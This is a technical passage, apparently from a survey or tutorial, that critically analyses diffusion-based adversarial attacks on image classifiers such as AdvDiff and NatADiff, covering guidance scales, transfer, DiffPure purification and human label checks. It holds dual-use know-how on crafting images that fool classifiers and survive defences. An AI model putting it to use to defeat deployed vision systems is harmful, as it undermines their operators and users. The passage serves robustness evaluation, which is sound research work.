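which matches the DPAC column to the last digit. The most likely reading is that DPAC built up its strength gradually while the comparison method used full strength throughout. In that case, the saving comes from the ramp and not from removing part of the gradient.

The two methods also have similar FID values at similar energies. The AdvDiff version scored 39.9 at an energy of 1,000, and DPAC scored 44.9 at 1,350. Running the AdvDiff version with the same ramp would show whether the projection helps. The test is still evidence that success can level off well before image quality collapses.

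Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested two strengths of guidance toward the runner-up class in their 2026 query-based attack. Averaged over eleven classifiers, their strongest variant gave these results:

| Queries per step | Guidance scale | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 11.7% | 67.5 |
| 120 | 0 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| 120 | 1.5 | 7.9% | 63.0 |
| 120 | 2.5 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

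With 120 queries, raising the guidance scale from 0 to 1.5 lowers accuracy by 4.2 points and raises FID by 3.4. Raising it from 1.5 to 2.5 lowers accuracy by only another 1.8 points but raises FID by another 4.4, a pattern the one-step calculation predicts. Doubling the queries lowers accuracy by nearly as much as guidance at 2.5, with almost no change in FID. When the attack's success rate is too low, a more accurate guidance direction may therefore work better than a larger scale.

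### Why scales do not carry over

Attacks use the word "scale" for quite different quantities. The table gives the approximate length of one push at a scale of 1, using the earlier example of a step with variance 0.01 and a gradient of length 5:

| Method | What the scale multiplies | Length of the push |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff with DDPM | Gradient times the step's variance | 0.05 |
| AdvDiff with DDIM, with $s$ restored | Gradient times $C_t$, about half that variance | 0.025 |
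| AdvDiffuser | The variance, as a maximum radius | 0.01 |
| NatADiff | Gradient scaled to length 1, times $C_t$ | 0.005 |
| VENOM | Running average of the gradient | 5 |
| DPAC | Gradient scaled to length 1 | 1 |

The same scale can thus produce guidance that differs in strength by a factor of 1,000. A scale of 0.7 is moderate for AdvDiff with DDPM but would have almost no effect in NatADiff.

The number of steps can also change the total push. Chen, Cheng and colleagues build on a formula that divides the total strength $c$ by the number of steps $T$, so each push is $(c/T)\,v\,g$. When a sampler takes ten times as many steps, each step already has about a tenth of the variance, so dividing by $T$ as well reduces the total push to about a tenth. AdvDiff's DDPM formula doesn't divide by $T$, so its total push stays about the same.

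The effect of a given guidance scale also depends on the classifier. Doubling a classifier's logits (the scores it converts into probabilities) changes none of its labels, but it doubles the gradient while the adversarial label is still very unlikely. An attack that uses the unnormalised gradient then becomes twice as strong, so two classifiers that make the same errors could seem to differ in robustness. The diffusion model matters too, because a guidance step of the same size can be small in pixel space but large in a compressed latent space.

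### Raising the scale after a failed attempt

One scale rarely suits every image. Collins and colleagues choose a starting value of $s$ for each target classifier and let NatADiff raise it during the attack. If the finished image doesn't get the adversarial label, NatADiff adds a fixed amount to $s$, gives more weight to a prompt that names both the true and the adversarial class, and generates the image again from the same starting noise. It stops after a success or a set number of attempts.

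Raising the scale only until the attack succeeds keeps guidance weak for images that need little of it. A higher final scale also suggests that the classifier is harder to fool on that image. But the hardest images get the strongest guidance, so their success is the most likely to come from damage to the image. Collins and colleagues saw artefacts in their targeted images against ViT-H, the largest classifier in their test, and believe that these inflated the success rate. Testers should save the final scale with each image and inspect the images with the highest scales first.

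### A procedure for choosing the scale

1. Choose about 500 combinations of true label, adversarial label and random seed, separate from those for the final test. Fix the seed for all the noise in a run, including the fresh noise at each DDPM step.
2. Generate every image with the adversarial guidance off. Record how often the classifier gives the true and adversarial labels, compute the FID, and have people label a sample. If a control image does not show its requested class, drop that combination at every scale.
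3. Start with one pass, so that the starting-noise scale has no effect. Choose a first value of $s$ at which few attacks succeed, and double it for each new run.
4. At each scale, record the success rate, the FID of all the images and the LPIPS distance between each image and its control. Have people check the labels of the same sample each time.
5. Stop when doubling the scale no longer raises success clearly. With 500 images and a success rate of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, so a gain of one point means little. Stop earlier if FID or the share of images that keep their true label crosses a limit chosen in advance.
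6. Try a few values between the last two scales and keep the smallest whose success rate is close to the highest acceptable one. Only then try more passes or a larger $a$, changing one at a time. Compare the result with the same number of passes at $a=0$.
7. Repeat the search for each target classifier with the same grid, number of tries and quality limits. Fix the settings, run the final test with new seeds, and publish the whole curve of success against quality.

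If image quality falls before the success rate becomes high, the tester should report the success rate at the quality limit. A low rate there may mean that the classifier is robust or that the guidance points in a poor direction. Trying a different interval, a clean estimate or a stronger attack can help the tester tell which.

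## Guiding toward natural errors instead of hidden perturbations

Even with a well-chosen interval and scale, a tester may not know what kind of mistake the attack has found. Collins and colleagues argue that plain adversarial guidance, the kind AdvDiff uses, tends to find the same kind as PGD. They generated an image with and without the target classifier's gradient, and the two versions hardly differed. In their view, the attack had only added a small hidden perturbation to a generated image, much as PGD adds one to a photograph. They designed NatADiff to produce mistakes more like those classifiers make on unaltered photographs.

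### Why the gradient leads to a hidden perturbation

As mentioned for AdvDiff, Collins and colleagues hypothesize that sampling tends to end at one of the many images, very close to natural ones, that an ordinary classifier misclassifies.

Extending the one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Negatives are centred at $-2$ with a variance of 1, people put the boundary at 0, and the classifier's logit for "positive" is $4(x+0.5)$, which is $-6$ at a typical negative. Now add 10,000 fine pixel patterns. Each has a natural variance of only 0.001 and changes the logit by just 2 per unit. To reach a logit of $+2$, or a probability of 88%, the attack has to raise the logit by 8. The most probable image with that logit divides the work in proportion to variance times squared weight:

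$$\text{visible: } 1 \times 4^2 = 16, \qquad \text{fine patterns: } 10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 2^2 = 40.$$

The fine patterns supply 71% of the rise, though each moves by less than 1% of its natural standard deviation. The visible value moves only from $-2$ to $-1.43$, still clearly negative. Without the fine patterns, it would have to move to 0, which is people's boundary.

### What AdvDiff's authors can answer

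Dai and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their original paper treats a small difference as a merit. It says that adversarial images should be visually indistinguishable from clean images with the same label, and it reports an LPIPS of 0.03 and an SSIM of 0.96 for targeted AdvDiff, the best scores of any attack compared. A small difference also protects the true label, for the same reason that a distance limit does, and the definition of an unrestricted adversarial example doesn't require a large difference.

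These are fair points, but the tester still learns little from a hidden perturbation. If PGD can already make the classifier fail on the unguided image with a small perturbation, finding another one during sampling mostly confirms a known weakness. Guidance also takes longer than PGD. In the runtime comparison by Collins and colleagues, plain guidance took 13.5 seconds per image and PGD took 0.3.

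It is also unclear which images the LPIPS and SSIM values compare. In the same table, AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks limited here to changing each pixel by 8/255, has an LPIPS of 0.72 and an SSIM of 0.21. Randomly shifting each pixel of a blank grey image up or down by 8 levels would give an SSIM of about 0.48, and a textured image would score higher. AutoAttack's values therefore probably don't compare its output with the image it started from, and the same doubt applies to AdvDiff's values.

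Dai and colleagues also claim that AdvDiff's images fool the classifier by combining features from the adversarial class. If those features are visible, the image should differ visibly from its control. Each description could be true of some images, but the paper doesn't measure how often each applies.

The AdvDiff paper's best evidence against the objection comes from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which AdvDiff fooled on 92.4% of images and AutoAttack fooled on 56.2%. A hidden perturbation should be less likely to fool a classifier trained to resist such perturbations. However, adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unattacked images, and the table doesn't include the error rate on those.

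In an appendix to NatADiff, Collins and colleagues test this more directly by averaging ResNet-50's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of each attacked image. This should disrupt a fine pattern but not a visible change. PGD's success rate fell from 99.4% to 14.5%, and that of plain guidance toward random classes fell from 99.6% to 35.2%. Other classifiers mislabelled 26% to 35% of the same guided images without averaging, so averaging removed almost all of the guidance attack's extra effect on ResNet-50. When guidance targeted similar classes, the rate fell only to 65.8%, so those changes were more robust.

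This supports the objection, though the plain attack in these tests guided only the last 200 of 1,000 timesteps, after most of the content had settled. AdvDiff's supplement may describe the same interval for ImageNet, but these tests didn't measure what plain guidance would do if it started earlier.

### Mistakes on unaltered photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, a dataset of ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong, which they called "natural adversarial examples." According to *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026), the photographs came from sources such as iNaturalist and Flickr, covered 200 ImageNet classes, and were kept only if ResNet-50 models misclassified them and gave the correct class less than 15% confidence. Other classifiers tend to misclassify the same photographs, which they rarely do with PGD images.

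A common explanation for these errors is that classifiers use context as a shortcut. If most training photographs of sharks show the sea, a classifier may fail on a shark lying on sand. Collins and colleagues took three ImageNet-A photographs and mapped where ResNet-50's gradient for the wrong label was strongest. For a school bus labelled "snowplow", it was strongest around the bus and the snowbanks beside the road. For a snail labelled "cockroach", it was strongest on the snail and its dark oval shadow, and for a power switch labelled "pay phone", it was strongest on the switch itself.

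NatADiff imitates such errors by mixing features of the adversarial class into a picture of the true class. In their conference slides, Collins and colleagues hypothesize that these features correspond to the misleading cues in real photographs. This is uncertain because, in the school bus example, the misleading cue is a snowbank, which often appears near a snowplow, but a prompt that names a snowplow is likely to add parts of the snowplow itself.

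### How NatADiff works

NatADiff uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 200 DDIM steps. For a tiger that the classifier should call "toilet paper", it works as follows:

1. Draw a random latent code and write two prompts, "tiger" and "toilet paper and tiger".
2. At each step, predict the noise three times: without a prompt, with the tiger prompt and with the prompt that names both classes.
3. Combine the three predictions by boundary guidance.
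4. From timestep 700 on, estimate the clean code, decode it into a picture and make several transformed copies. Average the classifier's logits over the copies, and take the gradient of the log-probability of "toilet paper".
5. Divide the gradient by its length and add it to the guidance with scale $s$.
6. Take the denoising step. Between timesteps 800 and 500, use time travel to take each step five times.
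7. Classify the finished image. If the label isn't "toilet paper", raise $s$ and try again, up to five attempts in all.

Averaging the classifier's gradient over transformed copies of an image weakens hidden perturbations because these fine patterns depend on exact pixel positions. A shift or crop changes which pattern would work, so the fine parts of the copies' gradients partly cancel. The parts that change larger shapes are more similar across copies, so they cancel less.

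In the extended example, suppose the fine parts of 16 copies' gradients are unrelated. Their average is then a quarter as large as the fine part of a single gradient, so each fine pattern has a weight of 0.5 instead of 2. The fine patterns supply only 14% of the rise in the averaged logit, and the visible value moves from $-2$ to $-0.27$. The attack is now visible, but the value is also close to the point where people would call it positive.

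Shen and colleagues averaged log-probabilities over the copies. Collins and colleagues found this numerically unstable because the sampler often passed through images that the classifier gave a very low probability, so they averaged the logits and then converted the result into a probability.

NatADiff normalises the gradient, so averaging changes only its direction. For ResNet-50, NatADiff starts with a scale of $s=50$ and the plain attack with $s=500$, but the plain attack guides far fewer and smaller steps. If all the pushes pointed the same way, they would add up to a length of about 62 for NatADiff and 70 for the plain attack on Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule. This estimate leaves out the repeated steps and assumes that the plain attack also normalises its gradient. The two attacks therefore differ much more in timing than in total strength.

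### Boundary guidance

Define two directions as differences between noise predictions:

$$v_y = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,y) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,\emptyset), \qquad v_{y\cap\tilde y} = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,y\cap\tilde y) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,\emptyset).$$

Here $y\cap\tilde y$ stands for the prompt with both class names, and $x_t$ is the latent code. With $g$ for the averaged classifier gradient, NatADiff's noise prediction is

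$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,\emptyset) + (1-\mu)\,\omega\,v_y + \mu\,\rho\,v_{y\cap\tilde y} - s\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

The weight $\omega$ sets how strongly the true-class prompt guides the image, and $\rho$ does the same for the joint prompt, which contains both classes. Both weights are 7.5 in the experiments. The weight $\mu$, between 0 and 1, divides the guidance between the two prompts. At the main setting of $\mu=0.2$, the true-class direction has a weight of $0.8\times7.5=6$ and the joint direction has a weight of $0.2\times7.5=1.5$. At $\mu=0$, the joint prompt has no effect, and only the true-class prompt and the classifier's gradient guide the image. The scale $s$ sets the strength of the classifier's gradient.

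If the joint direction were the sum of the directions for the two classes, the pull at $\mu=0.2$ would be 7.5 toward the tiger and 1.5 toward toilet paper. At $\mu=0.5$, the pull toward toilet paper would rise to 3.75. The printed algorithm can also raise $\mu$ after a failed attempt, but the published settings make that increase zero, so only $s$ changed between attempts.

Collins and colleagues justify the formula by what the diffusion network has learned about the two prompts, rather than deriving it from a probability model. The term "intersection" is also imprecise, because an image that fully satisfies both prompts shows a tiger and a roll of toilet paper, which arguably makes "toilet paper" a correct label. NatADiff needs an image with enough features of toilet paper to fool the classifier, but too few for people to see toilet paper as an object.

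### Success, transfer and resemblance to natural errors

Collins and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and the transformer ViT-H, generating 2,000 images in each run. They tested the images on those three and six more ImageNet classifiers, including two with adversarial training. The baselines were PGD, AutoAttack, DiffAttack, plain guidance, NCF (which recolours a photograph) and ACA (another unrestricted attack that starts from a photograph). These are the main results for images made against ResNet-50, with averages for the other eight classifiers calculated from the published rates:

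| Images | ResNet-50 | Average of eight others | FID to ImageNet | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattacked photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| PGD | 99.4% | 7.3% | – | – |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 41.6% | 64.1 | 76.8 |
| ACA | 78.8% | 49.6% | 65.0 | 77.9 |
| Plain guidance, random class | 99.6% | 31.4% | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| Plain guidance, similar class | 99.9% | 38.9% | 50.2 | 92.7 |
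| NatADiff, random class | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3% | 64.3% | 51.4 | 95.9 |

NatADiff fools the attacked classifier about as often as plain guidance does, and it fools other classifiers much more often. Its images transfer less well between architectures. Those for similar classes fooled ViT-H 45.3% of the time, compared with 72.1% for ResNet-152. The results for Inception-v3 were similar. When the attack targeted ViT-H and used random classes, four convolutional classifiers misclassified 68% to 74% of the images, but the artefacts in these images probably inflated the success rate.

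The 5.7% error rate on photographs is too low a baseline for images from Stable Diffusion. In a test of 50 images with weak guidance ($s=20$), ResNet-50 mislabelled 38% and the other eight classifiers mislabelled 33% on average. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues had also found that ResNet-50 often mislabels unattacked Stable Diffusion images made from class names. If classifiers mislabel roughly a third of the images even without an attack, plain guidance toward random classes hardly transfers, and NatADiff's transfer rate is about 20 points above the baseline instead of 46. A run with $\mu=0$ and $s=0$ would measure the baseline properly.

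The FID results are mixed. For random classes, NatADiff brings the images closer to ImageNet-A than plain guidance does, but DiffAttack and ACA score almost the same as NatADiff. For similar classes, where NatADiff transfers best, its images are further from ImageNet-A than unattacked photographs are. ImageNet-A has only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which affects the FID. A lower FID also can't show that the classifier failed for the same reason as on a natural photograph.

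Collins and colleagues also plotted ResNet-50's internal features for 12 pairs of classes. NatADiff's images formed clusters between the real photographs of the two classes, which the researchers take as direct support for the method. But the attack targeted ResNet-50, so that network's features would shift even if the images had hardly changed. Features from another network would be better evidence.

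NatADiff also transferred better than plain guidance on Oxford Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds. With a ResNet-50 target and random classes, its images fooled a ResNet-152 30.8% of the time and a ViT 27.6%, compared with 17.3% and 19.5% for plain guidance. The differences were smaller than on ImageNet, and there were only five images per breed.

### What each part contributes

The ablations use random target classes and ResNet-50:

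| Version | ResNet-50 | Average of eight others | FID to ImageNet | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance | 99.6% | 31.4% | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| NatADiff without transformed copies | 98.7% | 42.4% | 56.7 | 81.7 |
| NatADiff with $\mu=0$ | 95.2% | 46.7% | 67.7 | 78.9 |
| NatADiff with $\mu=0.2$ | 96.9% | 51.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff with $\mu=0.5$ | 98.5% | 65.9% | 61.7 | 80.1 |

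Boundary guidance is the paper's main new idea, but at the recommended setting it raises the transfer rate by only about 5 points, compared with 9 for the transformed copies. Even without boundary guidance ($\mu=0$), NatADiff's transfer rate is 15 points higher than plain guidance's, and it keeps most of the improvement in FID to ImageNet-A. That gain must come from the transformed copies, the earlier start and time travel. Collins and colleagues show an example of time travel's effect on an image but give no success rates without it, so how much it contributes is unknown.

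The paper introduced boundary guidance because, in early experiments, the improved classifier gradient alone didn't lead to natural adversarial images. But by the paper's own FID measure, most of the movement toward such images happens without boundary guidance.

The wording of the joint prompt had little effect. Across eight versions, such as "next to" and "behind", the average success rate ranged from 54.7% to 62.4%, with 150 images per version. Raising the scale $s$ from 20 to 200 had a larger effect, increasing success on ResNet-50 from 38% to 96% with 50 images per setting, but it also raised FID to ImageNet from 234 to 319.

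The settings for that last test need checking before reuse. At $s=50$ its success rate is 62%, while the main experiment reaches 96.9% with the same listed settings. The most likely explanation is that the test of $s$ made only one attempt per image. The algorithm for similar classes also probably has a misprint, since it picks the class whose name is least similar to the true one, while the formula in the main text picks the most similar.

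All this makes NatADiff slow. Including repeated steps, one attempt takes about 440 denoising steps with three noise predictions each. An image took 103 seconds on average on an RTX 4090 graphics card, nearly eight times as long as plain guidance.

### Whether the true label survives

Raising $\mu$ further improves transfer, and at 0.5 the Inception Score and the FID to ImageNet are better too. But at high values, Collins and colleagues saw that some images showed objects from both classes, and in others the adversarial class had completely replaced the true one. Both failures can improve the automatic scores, because any good classifier will assign the adversarial label to an image that really shows that class, and a clear picture of the wrong object, such as toilet paper, still scores well on image quality.

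They chose $\mu=0.2$ after looking through images and finding neither problem at that value. They also note that it has the lowest FID to ImageNet-A, but the scores at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 are 78.1, 77.3 and 77.8, too close to settle the choice. The value at which an image flips varied between pairs of classes, so one setting can't be equally safe for all pairs.

Collins and colleagues then showed 60 randomly chosen NatADiff images to 22 people and asked whether each contained the true class, the adversarial class or neither. People chose the true class 91% of the time, the adversarial class 7% and neither 2%. Collins and colleagues conclude that the method reliably keeps the true label, and they compare the remaining 9% with the 10% flip rate that Dai and colleagues reported for handwritten digits.

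The study is good evidence that most of the images didn't simply turn into the adversarial class. It is weaker evidence that they don't show both classes, which is the failure boundary guidance makes most likely, because the reported answers have no category for "both". Someone who saw a tiger beside a roll of toilet paper could truthfully answer "true class", and the image would count as a valid attack.

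The images also came from only 148 easily recognised classes, which Collins and colleagues chose because untrained people don't know many ImageNet categories. That is sensible for a survey, but the success rates aren't limited to those classes. The true label is most doubtful when class names are ambiguous or classes are closely related, so the 91% can't be applied to the full results. The study covered only images made against ResNet-50, which leaves out the damaged ones made against ViT-H. If all the participants saw the same 60 images, the sampling error is about 7 points either way.

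Even in the easy classes, 9% is more than the 5 points of transfer that boundary guidance adds, so flipped labels could account for that gain, though probably not for NatADiff's whole advantage over plain guidance. A tester could check this by having people label the images generated at $\mu=0$ and $\mu=0.2$ from the same starting noise, marking every class they see, and then comparing transfer on only the images that show the true class without the adversarial one.

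### Newer ways to look for natural errors

Some recent methods avoid drawing the adversarial class at all. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* includes test images made from prompts with misleading words, building on a finding that common properties such as "foggy", "humid" and "stretching" can cause classification errors. A prompt for a cat in fog doesn't mention another animal, so the image is less likely to contain one that competes with the true label. Such a prompt also fits the idea of misleading context better than "toilet paper and tiger" does. People still need to check that the cat is visible in the fog.

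AdvDiffEdit, the attack from *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, uses only the classifier's output labels. Without the classifier's gradient, it can't compute a hidden pattern directly, so its changes should depend more on what the diffusion model generates.

*Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (2025) presents RiskyDiff and reports that the images it generated to fool ResNet-50 also fooled three other ImageNet classifiers 39% to 43% of the time. AdvDiff's images fooled them only 6% to 8% of the time, as one would expect from hidden perturbations.

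*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) raises a different objection to both AdvDiff and NatADiff. When the attacker can't obtain the target's gradient, the direction of a generative attack may not match the target's decision boundary, and attacks that learn from the target's answers to queries work better. A tester who has the classifier's parameters doesn't have this problem when attacking that classifier. But NatADiff's transfer rates come from attacks made without the target's gradient, so they may understate what a query-based attacker could achieve against a classifier behind a public interface.

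## Checking the images and testing them on other classifiers and defences

Attack papers often report success rates on other classifiers and on defended ones, as Collins and colleagues did for NatADiff. But these rates also rise when images don't show the requested class, because a classifier that labels such an image correctly is counted as fooled, whether or not it is defended. A high success rate on many classifiers can therefore come from a strong attack or from images that show the wrong class.

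Dai and colleagues acknowledge that success rates hide this problem and suggest detecting it with precision and recall. They take a fall in precision as a sign of poor images and a rise in recall as a sign of flipped labels. However, recall can also rise for other reasons. It is 0.75 or 0.76 for both versions of AdvDiff and for AdvDiffuser, compared with 0.73 for the unguided model, so it hardly distinguishes the attacks, and people have to look at the images.

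### The digit study and a corrected success rate

Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to find flipped labels among handwritten digits generated by AdvDiff and by U-GAN, their name for Song and colleagues' GAN attack. Each person saw five images per digit from each method, for a total of 1,000 judgments per method. People marked U-GAN's images as flipped in 425 judgments and AdvDiff's in 102.

These figures allow a rough correction. If $r$ is the reported success rate and $f$ is the share of successes with flipped labels, the share of attempts that produce a valid adversarial image is $r(1-f)$. With $f=0.425$ for U-GAN and $f=0.102$ for AdvDiff, the MNIST results become:

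| Target classifier | U-GAN, reported | U-GAN, corrected | AdvDiff, reported | AdvDiff, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 88.5% | 50.9% | 94.2% | 84.6% |
| ResNet18 | 85.6% | 49.2% | 92.1% | 82.7% |
| LeNet5, adversarially trained | 79.4% | 45.7% | 88.6% | 79.6% |
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 75.1% | 43.2% | 86.5% | 77.7% |

The correction can change the ranking of attacks. On the adversarially trained LeNet5, U-GAN's reported 79.4% is better than the 68.6% of the Carlini–Wagner attack, an older method that perturbs existing images. After correction, U-GAN is well behind, provided that Carlini–Wagner's small perturbations did not change any image's true label.

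The calculation assumes that the images in the study were all successful attacks, that people's judgments were right, and that flips were equally common for all four classifiers. The first assumption matters little, because if the study sampled all generated images, every flip would probably still count as a successful attack, and AdvDiff's first figure would be 84.0% instead of 84.6%. The last assumption is more doubtful, because attacks on adversarially trained classifiers should flip more labels, as Zhang and colleagues' digits suggested.

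The corrected rate measures how often the attack produces a usable image. Measuring the classifier's robustness requires removing flipped images from the total as well as from the successes. For AdvDiff on the normally trained LeNet5, this leaves 84.6 valid successes and 5.8 failures per 100 attempts, so the classifier mislabels about 94% of the valid images. The flips therefore hardly change the conclusion about this classifier, although they greatly reduce the number of usable images the attack produces.

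The study has three weaknesses. First, it counts judgments rather than images, so the 102 flags could mean that nearly everyone flagged the same five images or that about two people flagged each of the 50. By majority vote, about 10% of the labels would count as flipped if nearly everyone flagged the same five, but none would if the flags were spread evenly. Second, with only 50 images, a flip rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Third, Dai and colleagues report no unguided digits for comparison, and people told to look for wrong labels may also flag some badly drawn ordinary digits.

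U-GAN did much worse here than in Song and colleagues' own test, where people confirmed 88.8% of the intended digits. The two tests used different target classifiers and questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the GAN attack in this comparison was weaker than the original.

### AdvDiff's comparison on ImageNet

The main ImageNet comparison has no human labels. Dai and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and counted any wrong label as a success:

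| Images | Success rate | FID | Precision | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided diffusion model | – | 12.3 | 0.94 | – |
| AdvDiff, targeted | 99.8% | 16.2 | 0.90 | 9.2 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 22.8 | 0.85 | 9.6 |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 26.8 | 0.70 | 38.6 |
| DiffAttack | 92.8% | 20.5 | 0.83 | 28.2 |
| U-GAN with BigGAN | 96.8% | 25.4 | 0.81 | 11.2 |

All the attacks nearly always succeed, so comparing their image quality is more informative. Targeted AdvDiff stays closest to the unguided model, but its advantage over the GAN attack is less clear on FID. AdvDiff raised FID from 12.3 to 16.2, and the GAN attack raised BigGAN's from 19.3 to 25.4. Both increases are about 32%, so much of AdvDiff's lower FID comes from a better starting model. The advantage is clearer on precision, which fell by 0.04 with AdvDiff and by 0.14 with the GAN attack.

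The AdvDiffuser row needs particular caution because it comes from Dai and colleagues' own version of the attack. Their version has an LPIPS of 0.21, while Chen and colleagues reported 0.03 on a normally trained classifier. Some difference is expected because Chen and colleagues started from photographs, but the tables don't show how much of it comes from the implementation.

Some numbers also disagree between tables. AdvDiffuser's success rate against the defence DiffPure is 28.9% in one table and 30.5% in another, and one of the GAN attacks also has 30.5%. DiffAttack fools the transformer BEiT on 78.0% of images in the main paper and 38.6% in the supplement. One GAN attack has the same three transfer rates, in the same order, for two different groups of classifiers, which is almost certainly a copying error. The FID values agree throughout, but differences of a few points in the transfer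 and defence tables are not reliable.

### Transfer to other classifiers

Dai and colleagues tested the images made against ResNet-50 on twelve other classifiers. The last column is an average calculated from their figures, without BEiT:

| Attack | ResNet-152 | Inception v3 | ViT-B | BEiT | Average of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 32.5% | 38.6% | 9.3% | 45.3% | 32.5% |
| AdvDiffuser | 18.3% | 20.0% | 18.5% | 79.4% | 21.4% |
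| DiffAttack | 21.1% | 43.9% | 17.4% | 78.0% or 38.6% | 25.4% |
| AdvDiff, targeted | 20.5% | 14.9% | 17.8% | 78.8% | 20.2% |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 52.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 81.5% | 51.6% |

Targeted AdvDiff transfers worst on average, even worse than AutoAttack with its limit of 8/255. This fits Collins and colleagues' view that AdvDiff's changes are mostly specific to the target classifier.

BEiT is an outlier, mislabelling roughly four-fifths of the images from AdvDiffuser and from both versions of AdvDiff, while ViT-B, another transformer, mislabels 18% to 36%. Because BEiT's error rate barely depends on the attack, the cause is more likely to be something the images share, such as the wrong preprocessing or a mismatch in the list of labels. Running BEiT on the unguided images would show whether the attacks cause the errors.

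Untargeted AdvDiff transfers more than twice as well as the targeted version. Dai and colleagues explain this by noting that attacks on unknown classifiers normally use the gradient of the original label, and that classifiers have different decision boundaries. The gap may also arise because untargeted guidance produced more images that don't clearly show their true class, as expected from the one-dimensional example. The worse FID and precision are consistent with this. Human labels on a few hundred of these images would show how much of the 51.6% is real transfer.

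Other papers' transfer rates for AdvDiff vary even more, from 6–8% in the RiskyDiff paper to 49.7% in Huang and Tang's. Huang and Tang may have run the untargeted version, since their figure is close to that version's average above. The papers also used different test classifiers and diffusion models. A transfer rate for "AdvDiff" is hard to interpret unless the paper reports which version it used and how the same classifiers did on unguided images.

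### Images that survive DiffPure

DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) purifies an image by adding noise and then denoising it, as SDEdit does, before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The June 2026 survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* calls DiffPure the canonical diffusion-based defence for images.

For ImageNet, *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) runs 15% of the forward process. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, this adds noise with a standard deviation of about 59 brightness levels, easily enough to mask a perturbation of 8 levels. In the Gaussian calculation used for AdvDiffuser, a change keeps 79% of its size along a direction where natural images have variance 1, but only 0.4% if it is a fine pattern with variance 0.001.

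Purification also makes classifiers less accurate on unattacked photographs. Amerehi and Healy found that accuracy fell by an average of 8.62% for ResNet-50, 5.60% for ViT-B and 6.79% for Swin-B. They note that earlier studies usually leave this drop out, even though a defender doesn't know which images are attacks and has to purify them all. Because purification itself causes errors, some of the errors counted as an attack's success against DiffPure would have happened without the attack.

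Dai and colleagues tested images made to attack ResNet-50 against the DiffPure defence. Untargeted AdvDiff succeeded on 75.2%, targeted AdvDiff on 41.6%, DiffAttack on 30.6% and AutoAttack on 22.2%. The average success rate over eight defences was about 69% for untargeted AdvDiff, 36.8% for targeted AdvDiff and 36.2% for DiffAttack.

Targeted AdvDiff's images thus survive purification twice as often as they fool ResNet-152. This suggests that many of the changes are broad enough to survive denoising but still specific to ResNet-50, which is some evidence against the idea that AdvDiff adds only fine patterns. The GAN attack with BigGAN does almost as well as targeted AdvDiff, at 40.1%, but Dai and colleagues say that GAN attacks often flip labels, so surviving DiffPure doesn't prove that an image is valid.

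The same caution applies to AdvDiff's 92.4% success on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In a later comparison, four classifiers of this type mislabelled 33% to 44% of unattacked ImageNet photographs. The error rate on unattacked generated images may be lower, but is unlikely to be zero.

### Diff-PGD's transfer and purification results

Xue and colleagues tested both of Diff-PGD's outputs, the moved photograph $x^n$ and its denoised version $x_0^n$, against purification and compared them with ordinary PGD at the same limit of 16/255. All the attacks targeted an unprotected ResNet-50, and each column shows the success rate after purification:

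| Image | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-18 | WRN-50 | WRN-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Diff-PGD, $x^n$ | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Diff-PGD, $x_0^n$ | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The gap on ResNet-50 is large, but Diff-PGD had an advantage. The purifier was SDEdit with five steps of a 50-step schedule, and Diff-PGD had optimized its images through two steps of the same process. Xue and colleagues used more steps for the purifier to avoid bias, but the attack was still optimized against the same kind of defence. In effect, the table compares PGD images adapted to purification ($x^n$) with PGD images that were not. This is good evidence that adaptation helps, but weaker evidence that realistic changes are inherently harder to remove.

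The purifier also added less noise than Amerehi and Healy's, about 41 levels instead of 59. The table has no row for unattacked photographs, so we can't tell what share of the errors purification caused.

Without purification, both versions transferred better than PGD to ResNet-18, ResNet-101 and two wide ResNets, at limits of 8, 16 and 32 out of 255. Xue and colleagues plot these results without giving exact rates. The comparison is fair for $x^n$, which has the same limit as the PGD image, but $x_0^n$ may differ more from the original image. All four classifiers also have architectures similar to the target's, so a transformer would have been a harder test.

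Xue and colleagues also tested the images on adversarially trained ResNet-50s, where $x^n$ succeeded much more often than the others. As with DiffPure, $x^n$ did better than the more realistic-looking $x_0^n$, so images that look more natural aren't necessarily more effective against a defence.

### Training classifiers on generated images

A classifier can also learn from adversarial images. Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on AdvDiff's digits, with 1,000 images per class, and compared it with one trained on PGD images:

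| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AdvDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.0% | 0.7% | 7.9% |
| With AdvDiff images | 99.2% | 16.8% | 32.6% |
| With PGD images | 95.2% | 79.2% | 13.5% |

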